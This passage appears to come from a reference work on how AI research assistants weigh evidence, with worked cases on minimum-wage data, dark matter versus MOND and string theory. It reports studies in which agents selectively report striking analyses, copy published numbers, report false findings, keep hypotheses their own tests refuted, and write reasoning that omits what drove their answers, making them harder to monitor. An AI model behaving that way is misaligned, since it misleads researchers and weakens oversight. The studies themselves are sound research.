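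A companion study, *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues, 2026), tested whether agents could reproduce 221 results using the original data and code. Claude Code got 93% right. Ten tasks were impossible because data or code were missing, and it recognised all ten. When it also had the published paper, it recognised impossible tasks only 63% of the time, and otherwise tended to copy the number from the paper.

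Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, found that estimates can also shift with the belief an agent is given. They gave agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 a paragraph stating a belief, such as that immigration weakens support for welfare, and told them to analyse the data rigorously. Each agent fitted 100 models over ten rounds and chose one to report. Agents given opposite beliefs got nearly identical results at first, but their results diverged as they fitted more models, and their choices of which model to report widened the gap. On immigration, the gap was 72% as large as the one between human researchers with opposite views.

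When both agents saw a similar negative association, the anti-immigration agent treated it as a finding, while the pro-immigration agent attributed it to differences between countries and adjusted for them. Each response is reasonable on its own, which makes the bias hard to spot. An AI reviewer found no major error in 86% of the reports, and most human reviewers agreed for 31 of the 40 reports they checked.

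Miao and colleagues propose an "m-value", which measures how extreme a reported result is compared with those from other plausible analyses of the same data, not whether the result is due to chance. When Gunsilius and colleagues asked GPT-6-Luna for a compelling finding on immigration, its result had an unremarkable m-value of 0.23. But the agent was 2.4 times as likely to choose that analysis when it looked at least as significant as the original result. An assistant could report both numbers.

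### Why the instruction matters

The studies' results conflict less than they seem to, partly because the studies measured different things. Alizadeh and colleagues recorded every estimate in the immigration study, while Gunsilius and colleagues tested the single finding each agent put forward. If an agent fits 50 models and reports the most striking one, the distribution of the 50 estimates doesn't change. Selective reporting would therefore be expected to change the verdicts but leave the full set of recorded estimates stable.

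An agent asked for any compelling finding can choose the hypothesis as well as the method, so it has many more chances to find something by luck than an agent that has to stay with the hypothesis about immigration and social policy.

Small changes in wording can also affect whether an agent complies. According to *p-hacking-skills*, the page of a software tool for studying this behaviour, Asher and colleagues found that two agents refused an open request for significant results but complied when asked for an upper bound on the effect. Claude Sonnet 5.5 declined to pick the smallest p-value from about 30 analyses of the minimum-wage data, and its replays showed no sign of selection, but it reported false findings in 74% of the simulated trials.

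The model's age also matters. Gunsilius and colleagues reproduced the effect of stated beliefs about immigration with Sonnet 4.6, but it disappeared with Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6-Luna. This improvement applies to only one kind of pressure, since GPT-6-Luna also had the highest rate of false findings when asked for something compelling.

A designer shouldn't rely on the model to resist tailoring its analysis to the data. A scaffold can make the agent write down its hypothesis, main analysis and rule for reaching a verdict before it opens the data, and an ordinary program can then apply the rule. For exploratory work, where fixing everything in advance would defeat the purpose, the scaffold can label the result as exploratory and rerun the agent.

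### Four reports on the minimum wage

The falsificationist assistant needs a claim that the data could refute. It might write:

> The claim under test is that the wage rise eliminated at least one full-time job per restaurant. The main analysis found a gain of 2.97 jobs (95% interval about 0.4 to 5.6). This refutes the claim if employment in New Jersey would otherwise have changed as it did in Pennsylvania. The result does not clearly refute the claim of no effect. The p-value for that claim is 0.025 before correction for the choice of analysis and 0.043 after it, with an upper bound of 0.052. The attached list gives every analysis run and its result.

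The correction applies only to the claim of no effect. The p-value for a loss of one job or more is uncorrected, but it is about 0.001, so the refutation would hold even if the agent's selection had made it ten times too small.

A Bayesian assistant would give its prior along with its posterior. With an invented prior, its report might read:

The prior for the effect is a bell curve centred on zero, with a standard deviation of one job per restaurant. The posterior is centred on a gain of about 1.1 jobs, and the probability of any gain is 91%. For a reader whose prior is centred on a loss of one job, that probability is 71%.

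This assistant also has to allow for selection. In the simulated trials, GPT-6-Luna reported a significant result 98% of the time when there was no effect and 100% of the time when there was one. Its report of a significant result therefore multiplies the odds of a real effect by only 1.02. A result that is still significant after correction by replay multiplies them by about 25, although that figure is based on only two false alarms. If the assistant has the full data, it can instead build one model that includes the competing measures of employment and check it as Gelman and Shalizi advise.

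An assistant that uses inference to the best explanation would look for a causal story:

The best explanation considered is that restaurants covered the higher wage mainly by raising prices, and cut few or no jobs. Meal prices did rise faster in New Jersey. One rival is that employers had been paying too little to fill their vacancies, so the higher wage attracted workers. Another is that something unrelated reduced staffing in Pennsylvania. A third is that the telephone survey measured staffing badly.

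It should hedge, because most of the relative gain comes from the fall in Pennsylvania, which New Jersey's prices don't explain. The report helps a researcher decide what to check next, such as payroll records and other neighbouring states.

Lakatos's assistant would place the finding in the record of its field:

In 1994 this result was an anomaly for the theory that employers hire fewer people when wages rise. David Neumark and William Wascher later found job losses in payroll records from the same states, and Card and Krueger answered with government records that showed little effect. Later research has left neither side clearly ahead. In 2019 Doruk Cengiz and colleagues studied 138 state increases and found almost no change in the number of low-paid jobs. In 2022 Neumark and Peter Shirley reviewed the American research and found that most estimates of the effect on employment were negative.

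This report keeps a user from overinterpreting one dataset, but published studies are also a selected sample. Card and Krueger argued in 1995 that journals had favoured studies that found significant job losses. An assistant that counted published successes would repeat that bias. It would also have to correct for a new bias if researchers fill the journals with findings they asked an agent to make compelling.

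## How would the four accounts treat a dispute between theories?

In a theoretical dispute, both sides may accept the same measurements and disagree about what explains them. For example, stars and gas in the outer parts of galaxies orbit faster than the gravity of the visible matter can account for. Most physicists conclude that galaxies contain large amounts of dark matter, which gives off no light. In 1983 the physicist Mordehai Milgrom proposed instead that gravity departs from Newton's law where it is very weak, a theory called modified Newtonian dynamics, or MOND.

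### The evidence on each side

MOND adds one constant to physics, an acceleration $a_0$ of about $1.2 \times 10^{-10}$ metres per second squared. Where the Newtonian acceleration $g_N$ is much larger than $a_0$, nothing changes. Where it is much smaller, the true acceleration is $\sqrt{g_N a_0}$. A star circling a mass $M$ at distance $r$ has $g_N = GM/r^2$ and needs an acceleration of $v^2/r$ to stay in orbit, so

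$$\frac{v^2}{r} = \frac{\sqrt{GMa_0}}{r}, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad v^4 = GMa_0.$$

The distance cancels out, so stars far from the centre should all move at the same speed, as astronomers observe. Milgrom designed the theory to give this result, but the formula also predicts the speed from the visible mass alone. A galaxy with the mass of 100 billion suns should rotate at about 200 kilometres per second, and one with sixteen times that mass should rotate twice as fast. Real galaxies follow this rule closely. Milgrom also predicted that faint, spread-out galaxies would depart especially far from Newton's law, and later observations confirmed this. Even critics such as Duerr and Wolf (2023, *Methodological Reflections on the MOND/Dark Matter Debate*) grant that MOND predicts the behaviour of galaxies better than dark matter does.

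Dark matter does better on other evidence. Cosmologists used it to predict the pattern of ripples in the cosmic microwave background, radiation left over from the early universe, long before anyone measured them. MOND also falls short in galaxy clusters. Frontier's *Modified Newtonian Dynamics and galaxy clusters* (2026) summarises a study of 106 clusters by the astronomer Françoise Combes, in which MOND needed four to ten times less mass than Newton's law but still needed some unseen mass. Combes suggests the unseen mass could be ordinary matter that doesn't shine, such as cold gas.

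The main weakness of dark matter as a theory is that nobody has identified what it is made of. The closest thing to a detection came in September 2026 from LUX-ZEPLIN, a ten-ton tank of liquid xenon deep underground in South Dakota, which recorded one collision that its team struggled to explain. Brown University's *LZ experiment sees surprising result in search for dark matter* (2026) gives about a 0.5% chance that known backgrounds explain the event. This misreads the p-value, which is how often known backgrounds alone would produce a result at least this striking. An assistant that copied the sentence would present a weak hint as near certainty. The team does not claim a detection. *Inferring dark matter masses and interactions from high recoil energy events* (2026) cites a dozen papers from September alone that try to explain the event, with proposals including many kinds of dark matter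 and two processes that destroy neutrons.

### A test that both sides accept

Some pairs of stars orbit each other at thousands of times the earth's distance from the sun. The gravity between them is weak enough for MOND and Newton's law to predict different speeds, and their orbits enclose too little dark matter to affect their motion. Cookson, Banik and colleagues (2026), in *A Quality Framework for Testing Gravity with Wide Binaries*, calculate that under MOND the widest pairs should orbit about 20% faster than under Newton's law, as if gravity were $1.2^2 = 1.44$ times as strong. Chae and Yoon (2026), who defend MOND in *Revisiting Data Quality Control and Multiple-star Modeling in Wide Binary Gravity Tests*, agree that dark matter couldn't explain such a speed-up, but the two teams disagree about whether the speed-up exists.

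Cookson and colleagues found no speed-up in data from the European satellite Gaia, and they rate Newtonian gravity as up to 1,500 times more likely than MOND. They argue that hidden third stars and chance alignments can make pairs seem to move too fast. Chae and Yoon report a speed-up at more than five sigma, the level at which physicists usually claim a discovery. They attribute the other team's result partly to a filter that discards pairs whose speeds are too uncertain relative to the expected orbital speed. This uncertainty is larger for wide pairs and for fast ones, so the filter removes too many pairs that are both. When Chae and Yoon simulated stars that obey Newton's law exactly, the filter made the wide pairs look too slow. They also object that the other team's sample had only 61 pairs in the range where MOND matters.

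A single modelling choice explains another disagreement. Chae and other colleagues studied 36 pairs of stars and found gravity 1.60 times as strong as Newton's law predicts. Saad and Ting reanalysed the same pairs in *No Gravitational Anomaly in Wide Binaries from Forward Modeling of 3D Orbits* (2026) and got 1.00. When they calculated the distance between the stars much as Chae's group had, they got 1.56. Their margin of error is large, though, so 1.44 is less than two standard errors above their result of 1.00. Saad and Ting's *High-Precision Differential Radial Velocities of C3PO Wide Binaries* (2026) finds evidence against MOND in 57 pairs, at 2.5 sigma or 1.5 sigma depending on which formula joins the strong-gravity and weak-gravity ranges.

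CNRS's *Gaia DR4* (2026) announces the satellite's fourth catalogue, which was released on 2 December 2026 and provides better data, based on 66 months of observations. An assistant answering now should mention that the published results use earlier data.

### Applying the four accounts

A falsificationist assistant would value the double-star test because both sides agree in advance on what a speed-up would mean. It couldn't yet report a refutation, since teams disagree about whether there is a speed-up. Duerr and Wolf, also judging by Popper's standards, already count MOND as refuted because Milgrom's original version can't account for the bending of light or the orbit of Mercury. Observations of gravitational waves refuted TeVeS, the best-known relativistic extension of MOND. A newer extension survives, but its designers built it to fit existing data, so fitting those data isn't a severe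 test.

Dark matter escapes refutation for the less impressive reason that "some unseen matter exists" is an existence claim, which no finite search can refute. *Annotated bibliography* (2023), a guide to the philosophy of astrophysics, reports the astronomer Stacy McGaugh's worry that, without a detection, dark matter resembles the aether, the undetectable substance that physicists once thought carried light. The assistant would therefore test particular candidates, such as the heavy, weakly interacting particles (WIMPs) that LUX-ZEPLIN looks for.

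A Bayesian assistant has to assign priors to two unfinished theories. Suppose it starts with credences of 0.3 in WIMPs, 0.6 in other kinds of dark matter and 0.1 in modified gravity, and thinks that experiments had an even chance of finding WIMPs by now if they exist. The failed searches lower its credence in WIMPs to about 0.18, but its credence in dark matter of some kind falls only from 0.90 to 0.88. Modified gravity is harder to assess because nobody can calculate how probable the microwave background is under MOND without first choosing one of its relativistic extensions.

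The assistant also shouldn't multiply its odds by 1,500 because of the double stars. Suppose it thinks there is a 20% chance that the filter or some other step is faulty, and that a faulty analysis would favour Newton half the time whichever theory is true. A result favouring Newton then has a probability of at most $0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.9$ if Newton is right, and about $0.8/1500 + 0.1 \approx 0.1$ if MOND is right. The likelihood ratio falls from 1,500 to at most about 9, and reports of the opposite result weaken the support for Newton further.

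An assistant using inference to the best explanation would weigh MOND's close fit to galaxies against dark matter's ability to explain galaxies, clusters and the early universe together. Duerr and Wolf add a test from the philosopher Samuel Schindler, under which an assumption introduced to rescue a theory is ad hoc if neither the theory nor accepted background knowledge gives a good reason to believe it. They find dark matter less ad hoc than MOND and its extensions, but the astrophysicist David Merritt regards dark matter itself as an ad hoc rescue. Whether an assumption is ad hoc doesn't settle whether it is true. Duerr and Wolf note that Wolfgang Pauli's proposal of the neutrino was ad hoc but correct, while the planet Vulcan was a natural proposal but didn't exist.

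Merritt has also argued that, by Lakatos's standards, MOND is progressive and the standard cosmology is not. Duerr and Wolf require each new theory in a programme to follow the programme's heuristic, keep its predecessor's successes, predict something new, and have some of its new predictions confirmed. They conclude that MOND lacks a clear core and a useful heuristic, and that its relativistic extensions have led to no confirmed new predictions, which they say even Merritt admits. That is a serious failing, but their last criterion is stricter than Lakatos's, because he required confirmed predictions only intermittently. MOND's early successes in galaxies still count in its favour. Duerr and Wolf also accept that Lakatos's standards allow its supporters to ask for more time.

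The table shows what each assistant might tell a user who asks whether dark matter or MOND is right.

| Account | Answer |
|---|---|
| Falsificationism | MOND's original version fails outside galaxies, some dark matter candidates have failed their tests, and results from double stars conflict. |
| Bayesianism | Dark matter of some kind is probably the main cause, with a credence of about 0.9 on rough priors, but no single candidate is probable enough to assert. |
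| Inference to the best explanation | Dark matter is the best explanation considered, because it covers clusters and the early universe too, though MOND explains the patterns within galaxies better. |
| Lakatos's research programmes | Dark matter has the better record in cosmology and MOND in galaxies, but MOND's extensions haven't yet predicted anything new that observers confirmed. |

All four assistants would agree that MOND's formula works well in galaxies, that MOND has trouble elsewhere, and that nobody has identified a dark matter particle. Only the Bayesian assistant and the one that infers the best explanation would tell the user which theory to believe.

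### When a theory has no known rivals

String theory is harder to judge because it has faced so little direct testing. It tries to unite gravity with quantum physics by describing particles as vibrations of tiny strings. Johansson and Matsubara (2009) point out in *String Theory and General Methodology* that decades of work had produced no new testable prediction. No experiment has confirmed one since, so a falsificationist assistant would withhold judgement.

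Many string theorists are nevertheless confident, partly because they know of no good alternative. Richard Dawid, Stephan Hartmann and Jan Sprenger defended this reasoning in their 2015 paper The No Alternatives Argument. Nobody knows how many rivals a theory has, because some may not have been thought of yet. If there are few, the theory is more likely to be right, and scientists who search for rivals are more likely to find none. An unsuccessful search is therefore evidence that there are few rivals, which indirectly supports the theory.

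Suppose a theory has either one rival or four, with equal credence, and that exactly one of the competing theories is true, each with the same probability. The theory's credence is the average of 1/2 and 1/5, or 0.35. Scientists then search for rivals, with an independent 50% chance of missing each one. They would miss a single rival half the time but all four only one time in sixteen, so finding nothing makes the odds 8:1 that there is only one. The credence in the theory rises to

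$$\tfrac{8}{9} \times \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{9} \times \tfrac{1}{5} \approx 0.47.$$

The rise depends on the prior, so a physicist who was already sure there were many rivals would learn almost nothing from the search. *Cosmological Inflation and Meta-Empirical Theory Assessment* (2023) quotes Dawid's reply that the necessary priors are plausible in a successful research field. Dawid also relies on two supporting arguments, which *No alternative to proliferation* (2017) sets out. A theory gains support if it unexpectedly explains something it wasn't designed to explain. It also gains support if theories chosen in the same way have later passed empirical tests.

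The physicist Carlo Rovelli objects in *The dangers of non-empirical confirmation* (2016) that string theory does have alternatives. He helped to develop one of them, loop quantum gravity, so he isn't a neutral judge. But his stronger point is that any theory lacks alternatives under suitable assumptions, which may be wrong. If physicists consider only theories that unify all the forces, for example, they exclude theories that describe only gravity. An assistant that reports that a theory has no alternatives should therefore state what it required of an alternative.

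An assistant's own failure to find a rival may be even weaker evidence. In the example above, suppose its ideas are so similar that it either finds every rival or misses them all, with equal probability. It would then find none half the time whether there was one rival or four, so its failure would leave the credence at 0.35. Asking it a thousand times wouldn't help if every answer missed the same rivals. This worry is realistic, given how often GPT-5.4 failed to think of the right disease for simulated patients. A designer could measure how often the assistant finds known rivals in solved cases, and have it report that rate along with any failed search.

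### Working on a theory without believing it

Whether to believe a theory and whether to work on it are separate questions. The American philosopher Larry Laudan called believing a theory "acceptance" and working on it "pursuit". As Duerr and Wolf explain, he thought scientists should accept the theory that solves the most important problems with the fewest difficulties, but pursue the one that has recently been solving problems fastest. Whether to pursue a theory can also depend on what success would be worth, how much a test costs and how many people are already working on it.

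Suppose an assistant has a credence of 0.05 that wide pairs of stars break Newton's law of gravity. It shouldn't assert that they do. But the new Gaia catalogue is free, and a confirmed departure from the law would change physics, so a graduate student could sensibly spend a few months looking for one. An assistant that didn't distinguish whether a theory is true from whether it is worth pursuing would tell the student not to bother because the theory is probably false. If someone asked it about string theory, it might make the opposite mistake and treat the thousands of papers on the theory as evidence that it is true, when they mainly show what physicists have chosen to work on.

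Duerr and Wolf rate MOND poorly on both counts because it has been slow to solve problems outside galaxies. They still think its successes should prompt more tests of general relativity where gravity is weak. They also concede that the search for dark matter particles hasn't made empirical progress either. The assistant could therefore recommend more tests of general relativity without recommending a career devoted to MOND.

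### Reporting what most experts think

For many users, the majority view among specialists is the best-supported answer an assistant can give if the specialists have examined the evidence directly, the assistant can't check it as well as they can, and their agreement rests on several independent kinds of evidence. A thousand experts who all rely on one argument provide little more support than the argument itself. The case for dark matter meets this standard fairly well, because observations of galaxies, galaxy clusters and the cosmic microwave background all indicate unseen mass. The claim that string theory has no alternatives doesn't meet it, because the theory's supporters may share the assumptions that exclude the alternatives.

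The assistant also has to state what the experts agree on. *Big Mysteries Survey* (Afshordi, Halper and colleagues, 2026) asked 1,675 people, mostly readers of a physics magazine and members of the American Physical Society, for the most likely explanation of the missing gravity. Answers involving dark matter got 53.4% in total, but no single candidate dominated, and MOND got 11.5%. In an earlier survey of 85 scientists at a specialist conference in Copenhagen, MOND got 1%, or about one person. Neither survey gives a reliable estimate for physicists as a whole, because the first was open to anyone and the second covered a single specialist conference.

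Such percentages aren't credences either. If every respondent were 60% confident in dark matter and 40% confident in MOND, dark matter would get 100% of the votes. So the assistant shouldn't tell a user that MOND has an 11.5% chance of being true.

False balance would mean giving MOND and dark matter equal standing because each has supporters. The assistant can avoid this, and still treat the minority fairly, by stating the majority view first and then giving the minority's best evidence together with its main difficulty:

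> Most physicists who study the question think unseen matter causes the extra gravity, though nobody knows what it is made of. A minority think the law of gravity needs changing. Their theory predicts the rotation of galaxies remarkably well, but it still needs some unseen matter in galaxy clusters. Astronomers disagree about whether double stars support the theory, and new data from the Gaia satellite may help settle this.

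## Can anyone tell which philosophy an assistant follows, or make it follow one?

A single answer seldom reveals which account of confirmation an assistant follows, because different accounts often lead to the same answer. For example, an assistant following any of the four would report that nobody has identified a dark matter particle. Researchers have therefore begun to examine the steps that agents take on the way to an answer. The largest such study found that agents often gather evidence and then don't use it. It also found that which scaffold the agents used made little difference to their success, although it compared only two simple scaffolds.

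### Turning traces into graphs

In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) ran agents more than 25,000 times on tasks from eight scientific domains. Four domains mainly require the agent to carry out a procedure, such as simulating a molten material or operating an atomic force microscope. A fifth, planning how to synthesise a molecule, requires more strategy. In the other three, the agent has to infer the structure of a molecule from its spectra, the ions in a solution from chemical tests, or the layout of a circuit from measurements of resistance.

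GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B were each tested in two scaffolds. In the ReAct scaffold, the model writes its reasoning and tool calls in one stream of text. In the other, it calls tools through a structured interface and doesn't have to write out its reasoning.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 then converted about 620 of the ReAct traces into graphs. Each point in a graph is a step, such as stating a hypothesis, running a test or interpreting a result. Each arrow links two steps, such as a result and the hypothesis it contradicts. An agent that conjectures, tests and revises, as Popper recommended, produces a graph with loops. One that reasons abductively produces arrows from several pieces of evidence to one hypothesis. An agent that calls one tool after another without revisiting earlier steps produces a straight line.

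| Pattern | Share of traces |
|---|---|
| No hypothesis revised at any point | 71% |
| Evidence gathered but not used | 68% |
| Hypothesis formed after seeing evidence | 65% |
| Hypothesis stated but not tested | 53% |
| Hypothesis revised after refuting evidence | 26% |
| Several independent tests of one hypothesis | 7% |

In one trace, Claude Sonnet 4.5 proposed that an unknown compound was a certain isopropyl ester. A simulation of that ester gave a signal from six hydrogen atoms where the real spectrum showed three. The model wrote "So this isn't isopropyl ester", but then submitted the ester as its final answer and blamed the mismatch on errors in the simulation. Duhem pointed out that logic allows this, but the model never tested the simulation, for instance on a compound with a known spectrum.

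The agents were also inconsistent. When they had to identify molecules or ions, their chance of succeeding in all six repeated attempts was below 5%.

### What the percentages count

Science News' *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?* explains that the 68% is the share of traces in which the agent ignored evidence at least once, so agents that gather more evidence have more chances to be counted. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which performed best and made the most tool calls, ignored evidence in 81% of its traces, compared with 35% for GPT-OSS-120B. But Claude also revised hypotheses after evidence refuted them in 41% of its traces, compared with 13% for GPT-OSS-120B.

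Similarly, the 26% is a share of all traces, and some may come from agents that never met refuting evidence. Those traces lower the figure even though the agents had nothing to revise. Dividing the number of revisions by the number of refuting results would better measure how often agents revise after a refutation.

The annotation may also exaggerate how often agents ignored evidence. Claude saw only 20 messages at a time, so it couldn't link a result to a conclusion that came much later. It also had instructions to leave out any link it was unsure of, and evidence without a link counted as unused. Experts who reviewed 25 of the traces agreed with 95.7% of its labels, but they may not have caught links that it left out. Claude also annotated some of its own traces. All three models date from 2024 or 2025, so the percentages are a poor guide to current models.

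The graphs don't cleanly separate the philosophies either. A Bayesian agent that tests a hypothesis and lowers its credence produces much the same loop in the graph as a Popperian one. Ríos-García and colleagues list one pattern, keeping a hypothesis while adjusting the tests, as both good practice and a breakdown. The philosophies disagree about this pattern, since Lakatos allowed what a strict falsificationist would call an excuse. However, all four accounts require an assistant to use the relevant evidence it has gathered. So the study is better evidence that these agents often followed none of the accounts than that they followed a particular one.

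### Right answers with wrong explanations

An agent can reach a correct result and explain it wrongly. Eulig (2026), in *Position*, asked coding agents to find a way to tell electrons from muons, their heavier relatives, in a simulated detector buried in ice. The agents could use photon arrival times. Three of the five agents given an open-ended prompt calculated the share of photons that arrived in the first 20% to 25% of each event. At 10 metres, this share averaged 92% for electrons and 69% for muons, so it distinguished them well. The agents wrongly explained the difference by saying that electrons produce a sharper initial burst of light.

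In fact, about 37% of a muon's photons arrived within a nanosecond of the first one, compared with 17% of an electron's. The agents' measure gave electrons the larger share of early photons because electron events contained about eight times as many photons, and a few late ones stretched the event so that most of the others counted as early. At 25 metres, where both particles produced only about four photons, the measure did not distinguish them. The agents had the data to discover their mistake, but none of them made the calculation.

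Eulig found that 4 of 20 episodes with Claude Opus 4.6 and 3 of 8 with two Gemini 2.5 models had a correct result but a wrong explanation. One person coded all the episodes, and all of them used the same simulation, so they show that the problem occurs but not how common it is.

Eulig proposes using an agent's explanation to predict what happens under conditions the agent didn't use to support it, then checking the prediction. Both Popper and Lakatos would have approved of this check, which exposed four of the seven wrong explanations. Eulig found the other three, about early photons, only by comparing the agent's measure with a better one he already knew, which wouldn't be available for a real discovery. He also devised both checks after coding the episodes, so someone still needs to try them on new cases.

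### Making an agent record its beliefs

Takahara and Mizoguchi (2026), in *Toward Auditable AI Scientists*, tried to enforce good habits with a scaffold called the Hypothesis Evolution Protocol. The agent registers each hypothesis with a prior and a reason for it. It then attaches each new result to the hypothesis, certifies that computational results are trustworthy, and states a new credence. The software blocks any change in credence without such evidence. It also lets the agent call a hypothesis supported only if its credence is at least 0.8, and refuted only if its credence is at most 0.2. The agent shelves any hypothesis it can't test further and gives a reason.

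They compared this agent with one that planned its work but had no such register. Both agents used GPT-5.5 and ran three times. The task was to find out which crystal structures a computer model of atoms favors for a family of compounds, and why. The planning agent spent 83% of its steps on tests and none on updating beliefs. The agent with the protocol updated its beliefs immediately after new evidence 78% of the time.

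This contrast is partly due to the experiment's design, because only one agent had a tool for recording beliefs. The other may have revised its beliefs without recording the change. Takahara and Mizoguchi also compared the agents' behavior, not the accuracy of their conclusions.

The record does make the reasoning easier to check. In one example, the agent lowered its credence in a hypothesis from 0.35 to 0.16, so the odds it gave the hypothesis fell from about 0.54 to 0.19. This means the agent treated the evidence as about 2.8 times as probable if the hypothesis was false. A materials scientist can judge whether that ratio was reasonable.

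But the agent chooses its credences itself instead of having a program calculate them from likelihoods. Every hypothesis that started with a credence above 0.7 ended up supported. Takahara and Mizoguchi acknowledge that the agent may have been right about these hypotheses or may not have tested them severely enough. The protocol also needs a capable model. In one of three runs, the older GPT-4.1 proposed three hypotheses and ran calculations, but never attached the results to any of the hypotheses.

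### Why some scaffolds help and others don't

Ríos-García and colleagues conclude that scaffolds alone can't fix agents' reasoning. This seems to conflict with narrower experiments in which access to Python, fine-tuning and prompts against confirmation bias all helped.

Their conclusion rests partly on a statistical model of which runs succeeded. In simplified form, it is

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = b_K K + b_R R + s + v + d + t,$$

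where $p$ is the chance of success. $K$ and $R$ are the language model's knowledge and reasoning ability in the domain, which the researchers estimated from separate sets of questions, and $b_K$ and $b_R$ are the weights on them. The other terms are the effects of the scaffold ($s$), the length of the tool descriptions ($v$), the domain and the breadth of the problem ($d$), and the individual task ($t$).

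Reasoning ability accounts for 41.4% of the variance in success that this model explains, domain and breadth for 30.1%, and the scaffold for 1.5%. These figures describe how often agents succeeded and don't measure how well they used evidence. They also exaggerate the gap between reasoning ability and the scaffold, because variance squares differences. In standard deviations, reasoning ability mattered about five times as much ($\sqrt{41.4/1.5} \approx 5.3$).

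A share of variance also depends on what the researchers compared. Both scaffolds only run the model's tool calls and return the results, and neither tells the model to look for refuting evidence or record its credences. A trial of two brands of aspirin would find that the brand explains almost none of the variation in pain relief, but it wouldn't show that painkillers don't work. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), which tested coding agents with three models and three scaffolds, even the choice of model explained only 2.7% of the variance in success, and the choice of scaffold explained 0.3%.

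Other comparisons have found large effects. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites a test in which Claude Sonnet 4.5's score fell from 68% to 34% when only the scaffold changed. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports that switching between ReAct and tool calling, the same two kinds of scaffold, changed GPT-4o's success rate on retail customer-service tasks by 27 percentage points. That test had only 15 tasks, so the difference was four tasks.

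The formula also gives each scaffold the same effect on every language model. If a scaffold helped one model and harmed another, the two effects would tend to cancel out. Eulig saw signs of such opposite effects with a five-step prompt that included a step for challenging the conclusions. None of the five Opus agents with this prompt gave a wrong explanation for a right result, compared with three of the five with the open-ended prompt. But both Gemini agents with the five-step prompt did so, while neither of the two with the open-ended prompt did. *MedicalHarness* (2026) defines a measure that avoids the problem by counting interactions between scaffold and model as part of the scaffold's effect.

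The tasks differ too. In the number games and ProteinWorld, a model lacks only one thing, which a prompt or a calculator can supply. An agent trying to identify an unknown molecule may lack several, including knowledge of the relevant chemistry.

Ríos-García and colleagues tested how much help agents need by starting some of them partway through an earlier successful run. In workflow tasks, such as building a model to predict a material's properties, one or two steps of the earlier run were enough to improve success. In identifying molecules or ions, agents improved only if they received nearly the whole solution. *From Scientific Observations to Mechanisms* (2026) similarly found that ready-made summaries of the evidence helped agents propose mechanisms, while a structured place to record their findings helped less because it couldn't supply evidence they had overlooked. The Hypothesis Evolution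 Protocol can't supply overlooked evidence either.

The fine-tuning results don't conflict with the study, because fine-tuning changes the model itself. Ríos-García and colleagues recommend training models on the quality of their reasoning. Their evidence indicates that replacing one simple scaffold with another did little for these models on these tasks. A scaffold could still help by taking over a specific step, such as calculating a posterior, when the model can supply the right inputs.

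### Why stated reasons are weak evidence

Asking an assistant which philosophy it follows is the easiest way to find out, but it is unreliable because language models are trained on a great deal of philosophy and can describe any of the four accounts fluently. For example, a model can state Bayes' rule correctly and still break it in the next answer.

The reasoning that a model writes while it works is better evidence, but not by much. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) found that this text can leave out what led to the answer. Science News reports that models trained on nonsensical reasoning steps can still give right answers, which suggests that the written steps don't always produce the answer. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that frontier models can increasingly solve hard problems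 without writing out their reasoning.

Even an agent's sincere reasons for one decision may not reflect a rule it follows generally. Eulig gave five agents the false claim that electrons produce a larger share of early light, and all five rejected it because of their data. One agent then defended its preferred measure by claiming that muons' photons arrive over a spread of 10 to 15 nanoseconds, although its data gave 6.7 nanoseconds at 10 metres. Anyone who read only its rejection of the false claim would have concluded that this agent gave up claims when the evidence refuted them.

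### An experiment to separate the accounts

This reference proposes changing one feature of a case at a time and seeing whether the assistant's answer changes, an approach that nobody seems to have tried. The cases would involve invented drugs, proteins and theories, so that the assistant couldn't recall the answers. The assistant would see the two versions of each case in separate chats, and in each chat it would state its credence and choose whether to assert the hypothesis, hedge, withhold judgement or reject it.

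Some pairs would differ only in an irrelevant detail, such as the name of the laboratory, to show how much the answers vary by chance. If an assistant's credences vary by about ten percentage points between identical chats, the average difference across 100 pairs has a standard error of about 1.4 points, which is small enough to detect a shift of five points.

The four changes would be:

1. Nine of twelve patients improve on a drug, and half would be expected to improve without it. The researchers planned either to treat twelve patients or to stop at the third failure.
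2. A theory correctly implies a measured value. Its inventor published it either before or after the measurement.
3. A protein is equally likely to be of kind A or kind B, and three readings taken together have a probability of 0.2 for each kind. In one version, a single mechanism explains all three readings if the protein is of kind A, while kind B needs three unrelated mechanisms. In the other version, A and B swap places.
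4. A theory has a long record of success. In one version, it also fails a single prediction, although the instrument is well tested.

The table shows how each account's assistant should respond.

| Change | Falsificationism | Bayesianism | Inference to the best explanation | Lakatos's research programmes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The plan was to stop at the third failure | Rejects the claim that the drug does nothing | No change | No change | No change |
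| The theory came before the measurement | More support | No change | No change | More support |
| One mechanism explains all the readings | No change | No change | More support | No change |
| The theory fails one prediction | Rejects the theory | Lowers its credence | Keeps the theory unless a rival explains the failure better | Keeps the core and records an anomaly |

Each account predicts a different set of responses to the four changes, so making all four could distinguish the accounts. But each prediction depends on further assumptions.

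In the stopping-rule case, the falsificationist must judge tests by their error rates, as Mayo does. The p-values are the same as in the example of nine heads and three tails, and only the plan to stop at the third failure gives a p-value below 0.05. The Bayesian should ignore the plan only if it provides no information about the drug. If the doctors planned to stop at the third failure because they had seen earlier patients do badly, the plan is evidence about the drug.

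The timing of a theory matters to a Bayesian if its inventor might have adjusted it to fit the measurement, so the case should state that nothing in the theory could be adjusted. But then an assistant that follows Zahar's version of Lakatos would also ignore the timing, because it considers only whether the measurement helped shape the theory. So would a falsificationist who follows Mayo, since the theory could still have failed the test. A third version of the case, in which the inventor did use the measurement, would show whether an assistant responds to the date or to the adjustment.

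In the protein case, Bayes' rule gives each kind a credence of 0.5. Douven's rule with a bonus of 0.1 gives the kind with the single mechanism $0.2/0.3 \approx 0.67$. An assistant that follows Lipton and uses explanations only to estimate priors and likelihoods should stay at 0.5, because the case includes both. This pair would therefore detect an explanatory bonus, but not every form of inference to the best explanation.

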